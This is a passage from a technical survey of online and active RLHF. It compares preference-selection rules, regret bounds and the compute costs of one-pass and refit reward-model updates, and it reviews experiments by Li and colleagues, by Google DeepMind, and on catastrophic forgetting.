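The rule can also waste labels, because it selects comparisons by how uncertain the reward difference is, without accounting for how much a label would reduce that uncertainty. When the reward difference is 5, one label carries about 1/38 of the information of a label on an evenly matched pair, so the direction stays uncertain and the learner keeps requesting labels for it. Multiplying u² by the slope of the logistic function would favour comparisons whose labels are informative. This is the idea of D-optimal design, which picks the data that most increase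 the determinant of the information matrix. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes several recent adaptations of it to preference data.

Das and colleagues prove that sampling prompts at random, rather than choosing them, can leave a constant gap in reward on the worst prompt. In their example, all but one of N prompts have z = (1, 0), and the exception has z = (−½, √3/2). A learner with far fewer than N labels probably never sees the exception and then picks the wrong response to it. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens at least 98% of the time and loses 9.2 units of reward on that prompt, but the loss averaged over all prompts is less than 0.001. The example is therefore a warning about rare prompts with high stakes, but it gives no reason to expect random sampling to do badly on average.

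Experiments by Das and colleagues give more practical support for active selection. On film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of labellers, a GPT-2 reward model trained on an actively chosen 5% of the comparisons was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. With 10% of the data, a policy trained using the active reward model won 60% of the time against one trained using the random model with 40%. Active selection also had a 60% win rate in a test on chat data with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, although the researchers had built that training set to make careful selection matter.

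### Deployment

In deployment, users supply the prompts and read both responses, so the learner cannot use a bad response merely because it is informative. Li and colleagues show the response a with the highest estimated reward, together with a second response that maximises

φ(x, a′)·θₜ + β·u(φ(x, a′) − φ(x, a))

The first term favours good responses, and the second favours responses that differ from a in poorly tested directions. Suppose β = 1, ℋ again has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and the learner has three candidates.

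| Estimated reward | Difference from the first | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1.8 | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The learner shows the first and third responses. If it received the same candidates repeatedly and its estimates stayed the same, about 13 such comparisons would lower the third response's score to just under 2.0. Under the rule, the learner would then show the first response twice and learn nothing more, which is correct once no alternative has a realistic chance of being better.

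The regret is of order d√(κT). Response a has the highest estimated reward, and a′ scores at least as high as the best response. The reward of a is therefore at most β·u(zₜ) below that of the best response, and the reward of a′ is at most 2β·u(zₜ) below it, so the average loss is at most 1.5β·u(zₜ). If the two responses shown do not differ in any uncertain direction, both are nearly as good as the best one. The sum of u(zₜ) has the same upper bound as in active collection, which gives the regret bound.

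Li and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one from *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021), which also includes both choices in the regret. The earlier method refits the reward model in every round and keeps every policy that no other policy clearly beats. It then compares the two remaining policies that differ most in uncertain directions. Its regret is of order κd√T, and the extra factor of √κ comes from an older confidence set for the refit.

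### What each method costs

The table shows the time and storage needed to update the estimate at iteration t. It omits logarithms from the guarantees. u_V is the uncertainty computed from V, which does not weight comparisons by their slopes.

| Setting | Method | Gap or regret | Time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Zhu and colleagues | κ√d·u_V(Φ(π⋆)) | O(log T) on average | O(t) |
| Passive | Li and colleagues | √d·u(Φ(π⋆)) | O(1) | O(1) |
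| Active | Das and colleagues | d√(κ/T) | O(t log t) | O(t) |
| Active | Li and colleagues | d√(κ/T) | O(1) | O(1) |
| Deployment | Pacchiano and colleagues | κd√T | O(t log t) | O(t) |
| Deployment | Li and colleagues | d√(κT) | O(1) | O(1) |

Refitting takes little compute only in the passive setting, because in the other two settings the learner needs a current estimate to choose the next comparison. In active collection, the selection rule depends on the estimate only through the slopes in ℋ.

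A learner can avoid even this if the prompts and responses are fixed in advance. Das and colleagues use V instead of ℋ in their practical version and note that their guarantee still holds. V depends on which comparisons the learner has chosen, not on their labels, so the learner can choose all T comparisons before collecting any labels, request the labels together and refit once, which takes O(T log T) time. The O(t log t) time in the table applies to one particular algorithm. Online RLHF needs repeated updates mainly because the policy changes and generates new responses.

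### What constant time leaves out

The O(1) in the table is for the update and doesn't include the search for the next comparison. The active rule in principle searches every prompt and every pair of possible responses, which is impossible for text, so in practice the learner searches a finite pool. The guarantee then covers only the responses in that pool.

A learner might request 6,400 comparisons from a pool of 60,000 pairs, each with d = 4,096 features. Computing u(z) for one pair takes about 2d² operations, or 34 million, so scoring the whole pool takes about two trillion operations per comparison requested. A refit to all 60,000 pairs takes only about 16 billion. A learner that rescored every pair from scratch would spend nearly all its time on the search, so the one-pass update would save almost nothing.

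There is a faster way. Each comparison changes ℋ by a single term, and Li and colleagues use a standard formula to update the inverse. The same formula updates the scores. If the learner has just asked about zₜ, with slope s, then the squared uncertainty of every other pair z falls by

s(z·w)² / (1 + s·u(zₜ)²), where w = ℋ⁻¹zₜ

Each pair now takes one product of two vectors, or about 8,000 operations, so the whole pool takes half a billion. The table shows the total work for all 6,400 questions.

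| Step | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Computing the features of the pool once | 1,600,000 |
| Rescoring every pair for each question | 13,000 |
| Adjusting stored scores for each question | 3.1 |
| Refitting after every label | 4.0 |
| One-pass updates | 0.4 |

With adjusted scores, the search takes seven times as much computation as the one-pass updates, and replacing refits with one-pass updates roughly halves the total computation for searching and learning. Adjusting scores requires a matrix that changes by one term at a time, as V and the one-pass ℋ do. In the theoretical version of Das and colleagues, each refit changes every slope, so the learner must rebuild the matrix and rescore the pool.

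All these figures are small compared with those for computing the features, which would take an H100 a little over an hour at the speed assumed earlier. The adjusted search takes about two seconds, mostly to read one gigabyte of cached features for each question. If the policy changes, the developer has to generate new responses and compute their features, which takes far longer than either the search or the update.

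Das and colleagues reduce the number of searches by scoring the pool once per batch and sending the most uncertain pairs to labellers together. Near-duplicates have similar scores, however, so a batch can contain many versions of one question. Adjusting the scores after choosing each pair prevents this, and with V the adjustment requires no labels.

The search is much smaller in deployment because the learner compares only a few candidates for one prompt. With ten candidates, scoring takes about 0.3 billion operations, far fewer than generating one response.

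O(1) also omits the dependence on d, which is manageable for the last layer of a language model but not for the whole network, because the matrix for all 8 billion parameters would have 64 quintillion entries.

### Reducing the number of labels

Most recent theory of online RLHF aims to learn from fewer comparisons and focuses less on the computation needed to process them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) presents an algorithm that reduces both. The learner requests a label only when the uncertainty about a pair exceeds a threshold. It needs on the order of d²/Δ² labels regardless of T, where Δ is the smallest difference in reward between a best response and any worse one. The learner refits on all labelled comparisons, but rounds without a new label leave the estimate unchanged, so the total computation for refitting also stops growing.

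This limit is of little use for text, where two responses can be almost equally good. With 4,096 features and Δ = 0.1, the limit is about 1.7 billion labels. Ji and colleagues also assume that the developer knows Δ, and they count regret for only one of the two responses. Their practical version uses DPO and relies on the model's own predictions for pairs it is confident about. It needed about half as many labels as ordinary DPO and scored 0.35% higher on a set of benchmarks.

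Another approach adds an exploration bonus when fitting the reward model. The learner maximises the likelihood of the labels plus a term that favours reward functions under which some policy would earn a very high reward. The fitted model therefore overestimates the reward of responses it has little data on, so the learner tries them. Three algorithms of this type, VPO, XPO and SELM, have guarantees for general reward functions, but the number of comparisons they need grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

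*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to comparisons with weak responses. Suppose two responses have rewards of 6 and 8, and the learner compares each with a response worth 0. They win almost equally often, 99.75% and 99.97% of the time. When the two are compared with each other, the better one wins 88% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore divide training into intervals. In each interval, a fixed policy writes the second response in every comparison, and the policy trained in that interval writes it in the next. They also base the exploration bonus on the predicted chance of beating the fixed policy's response instead of on the reward.

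The key step in the proof applies when a response's reward is at most 1 unit higher than its opponent's. In that case, the reward falls short of the best response's by at most 20R times the shortfall in win probability, where R is the range of rewards. The number of comparisons needed grows only polynomially with R. The method still uses old data at every step, because its objective sums over all the comparisons that the procedure running within each interval has collected so far.

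The guarantees of Li and colleagues lack this advantage because they contain √κ. But their confidence set is valid however the learner chose the comparisons, so a developer could combine the one-pass update with stronger opponents without adding computation to each update.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that the exponential losses allowed by the bounds for earlier bonuses can actually occur. In their first example, one response has a reward of 1 and two others have 0. VPO measures uncertainty relative to a baseline that mostly gives the best response, so it favours the other two. It then draws both responses from its current policy and compares the two poor ones, which gives no information about how they compare with the best. With probability at least 16%, it loses at least 0.5 per round for an exponentially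 long time. If the range of rewards is 20 times the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model, this lasts for over 240 million rounds.

Always drawing the second response from the starting model does not solve the problem if that model mostly gives very poor responses, because every good response beats them and the labels carry almost no information. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measure uncertainty relative to the current one. Their regret bound grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is here the strength of the penalty. For β = 0.02 the exponent is 0.505, close to the usual ½. The bound is polynomial in every parameter, but the analysis covers only a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and the bound grows with the square of the list's length. Their method still refits the reward function to the whole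 dataset each round.

Exploration bonuses may be unnecessary in some cases. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the possible rewards, a greedy learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. The penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps some probability on every response that model might give, so the learner continues to explore without a bonus. The proof assumes the learner fits its reward model to the accumulated data. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps a bonus and shows that the regret bound is smaller when the collected responses are diverse, although the bound still contains an exponential factor.

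Researchers have begun to connect this work with updates that need less computation. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026), whose guarantees also rely on diverse features, lists computationally efficient algorithms as future work and names online mirror descent as a promising way to build them.

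## Running incremental updates on language models

The matrix in the one-pass update is easy to store for a last layer with 4,096 weights, although a project with fewer than 4,096 comparisons would use less memory by storing them all. A matrix for the whole network would be far too large to store, so Li and colleagues tested an approximation of their method on language models. Researchers at Google DeepMind did not use the matrix.

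### Three ways to apply the matrix

Every update multiplies the gradient g by the inverse of the d × d curvature matrix ℋ̃. The most obvious way is to compute the inverse from scratch. With standard elimination, this takes O(d³) operations, because processing each of the d rows changes about d² entries.

Each comparison changes the matrix by only one term, so the learner can instead correct the inverse it already has. If A is the old matrix and s is the slope of the logistic function for the new comparison, then

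(A + s·zzᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − s·wwᵀ / (1 + s·(z·w)), where w = A⁻¹z

This is the Sherman–Morrison formula. Computing w takes about 2d² operations, and subtracting the multiple of wwᵀ from the old inverse takes about 2d² more.

The conjugate gradient method avoids computing the inverse by solving ℋ̃v = g for v, which equals ℋ̃⁻¹g. It starts from v = 0 and repeatedly moves v in a direction that brings ℋ̃v closer to g without undoing the earlier moves. Each step needs only the product of ℋ̃ with one vector. For a single comparison, the learner can compute that product without forming a matrix, because (s·zzᵀ)v = s(z·v)z. Taking the dot product of z and v and rescaling z takes O(d) operations. In a neural network, automatic differentiation can compute the Hessian-vector product, which is the curvature matrix multiplied by v. The software computes the gradient of the loss, takes its dot product with v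 and differentiates the result.

| Method | Order | Operations for d = 4,096 | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert from scratch | O(d³) | 69 billion | 67 MB |
| Correct the stored inverse | O(d²) | 67 million | 67 MB |
| Three conjugate gradient steps on one comparison | O(d) | about 0.2 million | about 0.1 MB |

The method in the last row becomes slower as comparisons accumulate. ℋ̃ is a sum over all the comparisons so far, so multiplying it by a vector in this way takes one product for every old comparison, and the learner has to keep them all. Storing the sum as a matrix avoids this but takes O(d²) time and memory again. Li and colleagues reach O(d) by using a different matrix.

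### What the practical version replaces

In the practical version, the curvature comes from the current batch alone. A multiple of the identity matrix, λₜI, stands in for all the earlier comparisons. The number λₜ, called the damping, grows during training:

λₜ = λ₀·min{1, f(t/T)}

Here f is an increasing function, such as a linear one. Li and colleagues set λ₀ to 0.8 and run the conjugate gradient solver for at most three steps.

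With a single comparison, the solver finds the exact answer in its first step, and the update becomes

θ′ = θ + η(y − p)z / (λₜ + p(1 − p)‖z‖²)

where ‖z‖ is the length of z. This is ordinary gradient descent with a step size that depends on ‖z‖ and on the predicted probability p. With a batch of eight, the size used in the tests of active collection, the update also allows for overlap among the eight feature differences. It still has no record of which directions earlier comparisons have measured.

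Suppose again that ℋ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and η = 1, and that the learner gives each response a 50% chance of winning. The feature difference is z = (1, 1), and the first response wins. The exact update moves θ by (0.004, 0.399), so nearly all of the correction goes to the second weight, which the data had left uncertain. The practical update with a damping of 0.8 moves θ by (0.385, 0.385). A smaller η would shrink both updates, but the practical one would still change the two weights equally.

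The growing damping makes later steps smaller, as in the exact method, but it shrinks them equally in every direction. It also stops growing at 0.8, which is the curvature that about three evenly matched comparisons would add if their feature differences had length 1. And the developer has to choose T in advance, which is awkward in a deployment with no planned end.

A developer who trains only a last layer with 4,096 weights can run the exact update without any of these approximations, because correcting the stored inverse takes far less computation than computing the features. Even inverting the matrix from scratch after each of 800 batches would take only about as many operations in total as computing the features of two comparisons.

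The approximations matter when training updates the whole network. The conjugate gradient solver uses four vectors, each with one entry per parameter, which together take up 16 gigabytes for a one-billion-parameter model at four bytes per number. A Hessian-vector product takes roughly twice as much computation as a gradient, so one gradient and three such products take about as much as seven gradients. If the data arrives in K equal rounds and each refit is one epoch over all the data so far, refitting takes an average of (K + 1)/2 gradients per comparison. By this count, the practical update saves computation only after about 13 rounds.

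Li and colleagues also replace the exact measure of uncertainty. For active collection, the current policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the learner requests a comparison of the ones with the highest and lowest predicted reward. For deployment, the learner shows the response with the highest predicted reward and another from the top 1/q of the n responses, where the developer chooses q.

Pairing the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards gives the learner varied pairs, but it is a poor substitute for choosing them by uncertainty. If the predicted gap in reward is right, the label is nearly certain and carries little information. The theoretical rule also ignores how informative a label will be, but it leads the learner to new directions as data accumulate.

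### The parameters that the theory requires

The confidence bound behind all the guarantees holds for

η = ½ log 2 + BL + 1 and λ = 84√2·η·(dL² + BL³)

For B = L = 1 and 4,096 features, η is about 2.35 and λ is about 1.14 million. The tests never used damping above 0.8.

With L = 1, a feature difference has length at most 2 and the slope is at most 0.25, so one comparison adds at most 1 to the curvature in any direction. It would take more than a million comparisons in the same direction to add as much curvature as the matrix starts with. Each comparison would move θ by about two millionths at most, so after 6,400 comparisons the model would still predict a probability between 49% and 51% for every pair. Those probabilities would be useless, though the model might still rank responses reasonably well, because ranking depends only on the sign of z·θ.

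Active selection would hardly work either. Even if all 6,400 comparisons tested the same direction, the uncertainty about it would fall by at most 0.3%, so the learner would keep choosing the comparisons with the longest feature differences.

The bound is also uninformative at these settings. After 6,400 comparisons, the constants in the proof limit the error in a predicted reward difference to about 26, with 99% probability, but B = L = 1 already limits that error to 4.

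Larger values of B and L increase λ. Li and colleagues measured a κ of about 172, which requires BL to be at least 2.6. If L is still 1, λ rises to 1.9 million.

Constants in worst-case proofs are often much larger than an algorithm needs, so a small λ may well be a good choice. But no theorem covers the algorithm used in the experiments, which differs from the analyzed one in its matrix, its λ and how it chooses comparisons. The case for using it on language models therefore depends on the experimental results.

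### Accuracy on Llama and Qwen

The main dataset was UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, all rated by GPT-4. Li and colleagues used a version that pairs the highest-rated response to each prompt, labeled as preferred, with a random one of the other three.

The passive-collection experiments used 30,000 sampled comparisons to train reward models on features from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The Llama reward model was also trained on a mixture of public preference datasets. In all three cases, the one-pass method reached a lower loss and a higher accuracy on new pairs than maximum likelihood estimation with stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

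This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a one-pass method can reach a lower training loss than maximum likelihood on the same data only if the maximum likelihood fit has not converged. When Li and colleagues combined both methods with Adam, the one-pass method stayed ahead by a smaller margin. They think this is because Adam already uses some information about curvature. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients.

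In their tests of active collection, Li and colleagues allowed each method only 6,400 comparisons from the UltraFeedback training set. They tested each kind of update with both active and random selection. The table lists their maximum likelihood baseline as a refit.

| Selection and update | Llama 3 accuracy | Llama 3 time | Qwen2.5 accuracy | Qwen2.5 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, refit | 69.51% | 4,876 s | 67.36% | 4,653 s |
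| Random, one-pass | 68.97% | 1,456 s | 66.80% | 1,312 s |
| Active, refit | 69.82% | 4,982 s | 67.25% | 4,701 s |
| Active, one-pass | 70.43% | 1,489 s | 67.11% | 1,325 s |

With active selection, the one-pass method was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the refit on Llama 3 and 0.1 points less accurate on Qwen2.5. With random selection, it was about half a point less accurate on both models. Random selection is a cleaner test of the updates, because the method doesn't influence which comparisons it learns from. The reported spread in accuracy is 0.3 to 0.6 points, so the differences are too small to establish that either update is more accurate.

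Active selection raised the one-pass method's accuracy by 1.5 points on Llama 3. In the other three cases it changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.3 points, so the benefit of active selection is less consistent than the saving in time. It is also unclear how the practical selection rule was applied here, because it ranks several responses per prompt and this dataset has labels for only one pair per prompt.

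With so few comparisons, a fully converged refit might not have been a good baseline. A classical result on random points implies that 4,096 weights can almost always fit 6,400 random labels perfectly, since 6,400 is well below twice 4,096. When the fit is perfect, the maximum likelihood estimate doesn't exist, because the optimiser can always reduce the loss further by making the weights larger. The refit's accuracy then depends on when the optimiser stops or how strongly the developer regularises the weights. The theory that maximum likelihood has the smallest error applies to datasets with many more comparisons than weights.

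### Why the speed-up is only threefold

The one-pass method was 3.3 times as fast as the refit on Llama 3 and 3.5 times as fast on Qwen2.5. If each batch has eight comparisons, there are 800 updates. A refit on all the data after each one would process

8 + 16 + … + 6,400 ≈ 2.56 million

comparisons per epoch, about 400 times as many as a single pass. The cost of selection can't explain the difference, because the ratios are almost the same with random selection.

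Li and colleagues do not explain the gap or break down the times. The measured time was 83 minutes, so the refit can't have run the language model on all the old comparisons at every update. At the speed and the 1,600 tokens per comparison assumed earlier, that would take 46 hours on one H100 and nearly six hours on eight.

Both methods may have spent most of their time on the same fixed work, such as running the language model once on each comparison, and the refits may have used cached features. On Llama 3, the measured times would fit 1,480 seconds of fixed work, nine seconds for all the one-pass updates and 3,500 seconds for all the refits. Alternatively, the baseline may have made only a few passes over the data in total, rather than refitting on everything after each batch.

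The savings in a longer run depend on which explanation is correct. If refits went through all the cached features, doubling the number of comparisons would quadruple the time for refitting and double everything else, so the speed-up on Llama 3 would grow from 3.3 to 5.7. If the baseline made a fixed number of passes, the speed-up would stay at 3.3. Timing the same code on 12,800 comparisons would show which explanation is correct. Until then, the measured speed-up is not evidence that the baseline's cost grew quadratically.

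### Deployment and training the whole network

To simulate deployment, Li and colleagues split a set of prompts into 20 parts and processed them in order. The policy, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, wrote 64 responses with different random seeds. The learner chose two of them, and a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model took the place of the user. The learner then updated its own reward model and the policy before starting the next part.

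The experiments compared four ways to choose the pair of responses: two at random, the best two, the best and the worst, and the best and another from near the top. The last, which is the practical rule for deployment, earned the highest cumulative reward with both kinds of update. This supports the idea that the second response should be good but different from the first.

In another deployment test, they trained all the parameters of a small, one-billion-parameter reward model instead of only its last layer. Over 20 parts, the one-pass method performed about as well as maximum likelihood when both used the same rule for choosing responses. This is their most relevant result for developers who train whole networks, where the exact method is impossible. The result concerns performance, though, and the speed-up measured for the last layer may not carry over, because Hessian-vector products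 take much more computation in a full network.

Li and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly with DPO, without a reward model. This approach did better than choosing responses at random but earned less cumulative reward than the methods that used their selection rule.

### Incremental training at Google DeepMind

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested incremental updates on a larger model. Their policy and reward model both started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after supervised fine-tuning. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. They used each prompt once and collected one label for it, in batches of 64.

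The preference labels came from a simulator, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair of responses, it computed two rewards, converted them to a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and sampled the label using that probability. The same simulator measured performance as a win rate, the average probability of preferring the trained policy's response to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts.

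They compared four algorithms.

| Algorithm | Responses to label | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | From the starting model | Fitted once to all the data | Trained once, afterwards |
| Periodic | From the latest retrained policy | Refitted to all the data every 400 batches | Retrained from the start after each refit |
| Online | From the current policy | Adjusted after every batch | Adjusted after every batch |
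| Information-directed | The pair with the most uncertain outcome, from the current policy | As in online, plus a model of uncertainty | As in online |

To update the reward model incrementally, the learner adds up the gradients for the 64 new comparisons, limits the size of the total and takes one AdamW step, which changes the whole network. The method has no equivalent of the matrix ℋ. It keeps information about old comparisons only in the current parameters and the optimiser's running averages.

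The offline algorithm also fits its reward model in a single pass over the batches. If a one-epoch refit takes the comparisons in their original order with the same learning rates, it repeats exactly the steps an incremental learner has already taken and gains nothing. A refit can produce a different model only if the developer shuffles old and new comparisons together, changes the learning rate over the course of the run, or trains for more epochs.

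### Preventing collapse

Asghari and colleagues report that when earlier online algorithms update the policy after every batch, the policy improves for a number of batches and then gets much worse. A developer can go back to a copy of the policy from before the collapse, or lower the learning rate to delay it, but both remedies gave a worse policy than the method the team eventually used.

Their policy update is a version of REINFORCE, which raises the probability of responses with a positive signal and lowers the probability of the others. The signal for a response Y paired with Y′ is the reward model's predicted probability that Y wins, minus ½. If that probability is 60%, the signal is +0.1 for Y and −0.1 for Y′.

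Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. An illustrative ε of 0.05 would change signals of +0.10 and −0.10 to +0.15 and −0.05, and two equally good responses would each get +0.05 instead of zero. With the nudge, the policy no longer collapsed, and the learning rate could stay the same.

The paper does not explain why adding a positive constant to the signal works. In ordinary REINFORCE, adding the same constant to every signal doesn't change the average update. Here, each token in a candidate response is sampled from only the five that the policy considers most likely, but the update adjusts the probabilities of all tokens. A positive constant therefore moves probability towards those five tokens and away from the rest. This may be what stops the policy from drifting towards text that it would never normally write.

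A penalty also keeps each new policy close to an anchor, a slowly moving average of past parameters. The usual penalty limits the policy's total distance from the starting model. Because this anchor follows the policy, it mainly limits how quickly the policy can move, which suits a long run of small updates. The anchor was not enough by itself, because the collapse still happened without the nudge. Policies that Wolf and colleagues carried over from one round to the next also failed to recover from over-optimisation.

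Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model. The best of these runs outperformed offline RLHF but was not competitive with their online algorithm. Together with the DPO result of Li and colleagues, this suggests that it is worth keeping the reward model up to date during online training, although neither test covers every direct method.

### Choosing comparisons by disagreement

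For each prompt, both algorithms generate 16 responses and select a pair to be labeled. The online algorithm selects the pair at random, while the information-directed algorithm selects the one whose outcome is hardest to predict under its model of uncertainty.

That model consists of 100 pairs of small networks, which take the output of the reward model's main network as their input. In each pair, one network keeps its random initial weights, and the other learns from the labels. Each pair's reward estimate is the main estimate plus the outputs of its two networks. Training brings the 100 estimates together on responses like those in the data, while the fixed networks keep them apart on unfamiliar responses. Together, the small networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

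The learner computes the predicted probability of winning 100 times for each of the 120 possible pairs of responses, and selects the pair for which these probabilities vary most. Choosing by uncertainty about the reward difference could instead select a pair whose winner is already clear. Suppose half of the estimates put the difference at 5 and the other half at 6. The predicted probabilities are 99.3% and 99.8%, so a label would add little information. If the estimates are −0.5 and 0.5, they are just as far apart in reward, but the probabilities are 38% and 62%, so a label would be informative.

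One prompt asked whether a comment on drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was two ways of writing "positive", and the most informative was "positive" and "neutral".

This way of measuring uncertainty also takes a constant amount of computation per comparison. The small networks learn from each batch once while the main network stays fixed. The learner doesn't need old comparisons or a matrix, but there is no proven bound on its errors.

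### Where the tenfold gain comes from

The information-directed algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. This measured gain of more than ten times combines the effects of online updating and exploration, and Asghari and colleagues give no equivalent figure for online updating alone.

The performance gap between the online and information-directed algorithms is a fairly clean measure of the effect of exploration, because both use the same update rules. Their reward models have different final layers, but Asghari and colleagues found that the more complex one did not help the other algorithms. The information-directed algorithm performed considerably better, so a substantial part of the gain comes from choosing better questions.

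The difference between offline and online is harder to interpret. The online algorithm collects labels on responses from the current policy, adds the nudge, and trains the policy on the best and worst of 16 responses as well as on the labelled pair. Any of these could improve the win rate even if the learner refitted the reward model from scratch after every batch. The periodic algorithm refits the reward model, but it also retrains the policy and uses the same policy to write responses for 400 batches at a time. Its first refit comes after 25,600 labels, so it is still identical to offline RLHF when the tenfold gain appears.

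Isolating the effect of incremental fitting would require keeping the online algorithm unchanged and replacing only the reward-model update with a refit on all the data. The experiment did not include this test. It shows that a reward model trained on each comparison once can support a very good policy, which is what a developer with a limited budget needs to know, but it doesn't show that the model is as accurate as a refit would be.

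The abstract also gives a gain of 1,000 times, which is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

w(n) = 1 − ½(n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates w after n labels, with separate constants a and b for the offline and information-directed algorithms. According to these curves, one million labels with information-directed exploration would match one billion with offline RLHF. The experiment stopped at 200,000 labels, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data.

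A projection this long is sensitive to small errors in the exponent b. Going from a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold gain at one million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed algorithm as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the projected gain would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that both win rates eventually approach 100%. In addition, the simulated labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which human labels probably do not.

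### Computation in the online run

Asghari and colleagues call frequent retraining "computationally onerous" but report no training times, hardware or operation counts for any of the four algorithms. Their description does give enough detail to count the responses each algorithm generates, and generating responses is a large part of the computation in policy training.

Offline RLHF generates two responses per prompt for labelling and two more when it trains the policy. After every 400 batches, the periodic algorithm repeats the policy training on all the prompts so far. Including a final refit after all 200,000 prompts, it goes through 4.6 times as many prompts as a single run. The online algorithm generates 16 responses for each labelled prompt and then 16 for each prompt in a second batch of the same size, which it uses only to train the policy.

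| Algorithm | Responses generated per label |
|---|---|
| Offline | 4 |
| Periodic, every 400 batches | 11 |
| Online or information-directed | 32 |

For the same number of labels, the online algorithm generates about three times as many responses as the periodic one. By this measure, periodic retraining would take more compute only with about 30 or more refits over the run, or about one every 100 batches. The compute saved by incremental updates in this experiment therefore depends on how often the developer would otherwise have retrained.

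The comparison looks better for the online approach at equal performance, where it would need a tenth as many labels for a similar amount of generation. The information-directed algorithm would generate at most 640,000 responses to collect and learn from 20,000 labels, while offline RLHF would generate 800,000 for 200,000 labels.

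## What goes wrong when old comparisons are discarded

A one-pass learner doesn't revisit old comparisons when it updates, but it can keep them on disk, where they take up little space. Most of the failures below come from not revisiting them, and most of the remedies need the stored text.

### Features that change

Li and colleagues' guarantees hold only if the features stay fixed. If training changes the whole network, the curvature matrix ℋ is still based on the old feature differences.

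Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and the learner has seen 396 evenly matched comparisons, all with z = (1, 0). Each one adds 0.25 to the first diagonal entry of ℋ, so the diagonal entries are now 100 and 1. Further training then changes the features, so the same pairs of responses now have z = (0.8, 0.6).

| New feature difference | Uncertainty from the old ℋ | Correct uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
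| (0.8, 0.6), tested 396 times | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| (1, 0), mostly untested | 0.10 | 0.61 |

Both estimates are wrong by a factor of six. A learner that selects comparisons by uncertainty would keep selecting pairs it has already tested 396 times. It would also learn almost nothing from a comparison with z = (1, 0). If it gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred and the first is preferred, the predicted reward difference rises by 0.005, whereas it would rise by 0.17 with a matrix rebuilt from the new features.

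This failure is easy to miss because training usually adjusts the last layer along with the rest of the network, so the model's predictions can stay accurate while its uncertainty estimates become useless.

The same problem occurs in neural-linear bandits, which run a linear bandit algorithm on the last layer of a network. Zahavy and Mannor (2019) point out in *Neural Linear Bandits* that training the network destroys the information gathered with the old features. The most reliable remedy is to store every example and recompute its features after each round of training. Recomputing the features of 1.4 million comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 26 hours on one H100. A random sample of 100,000 comparisons takes under two hours and, if the features are roughly bell-shaped, is enough to estimate uncertainties with 4,096 features to within about 25%.

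*Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching* (Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) tried storing only a small buffer of examples. After the network changes, the method computes the old and new features of the examples in the buffer. It then adjusts the inverse matrix so that each example has about the same uncertainty as before, and uses the network's current last layer as the new estimate of the weights. In tests on small networks, it performed about as well as storing every example.

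Estimating the matrix from stored comparisons is less promising for a large reward model. With 4,096 features, a symmetric matrix has 8.4 million independent entries. Each stored comparison provides only one constraint on them, so a buffer of a few thousand comparisons leaves most of the matrix undetermined.

### Forgetting

In the linear one-pass update, ℋ limits changes that would contradict old comparisons. Ordinary gradient steps on a network have no such safeguard. Each new comparison changes weights that also determine the scores of old responses, and the loss no longer includes the old comparisons that would correct those scores. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

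Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, measured forgetting in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They trained the model with DPO on one kind of preference and then on another, without returning to the first. DPO treats the change in a response's log-probability as its reward, so the results are also relevant to reward models. The table shows how often training raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. An untrained model scores 50%.

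| Dataset | First objective, then second | First objective, before | First objective, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
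| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction-following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

In the first row, the model lost two thirds of its earlier gain. It lost nothing when the objectives were compatible, as on UltraFeedback, or when the first signal was very strong. Some of the losses may reflect real conflict between the objectives. On HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness alone lowered the helpfulness score to 38.1%, so a model trained on both at once might also have to compromise.

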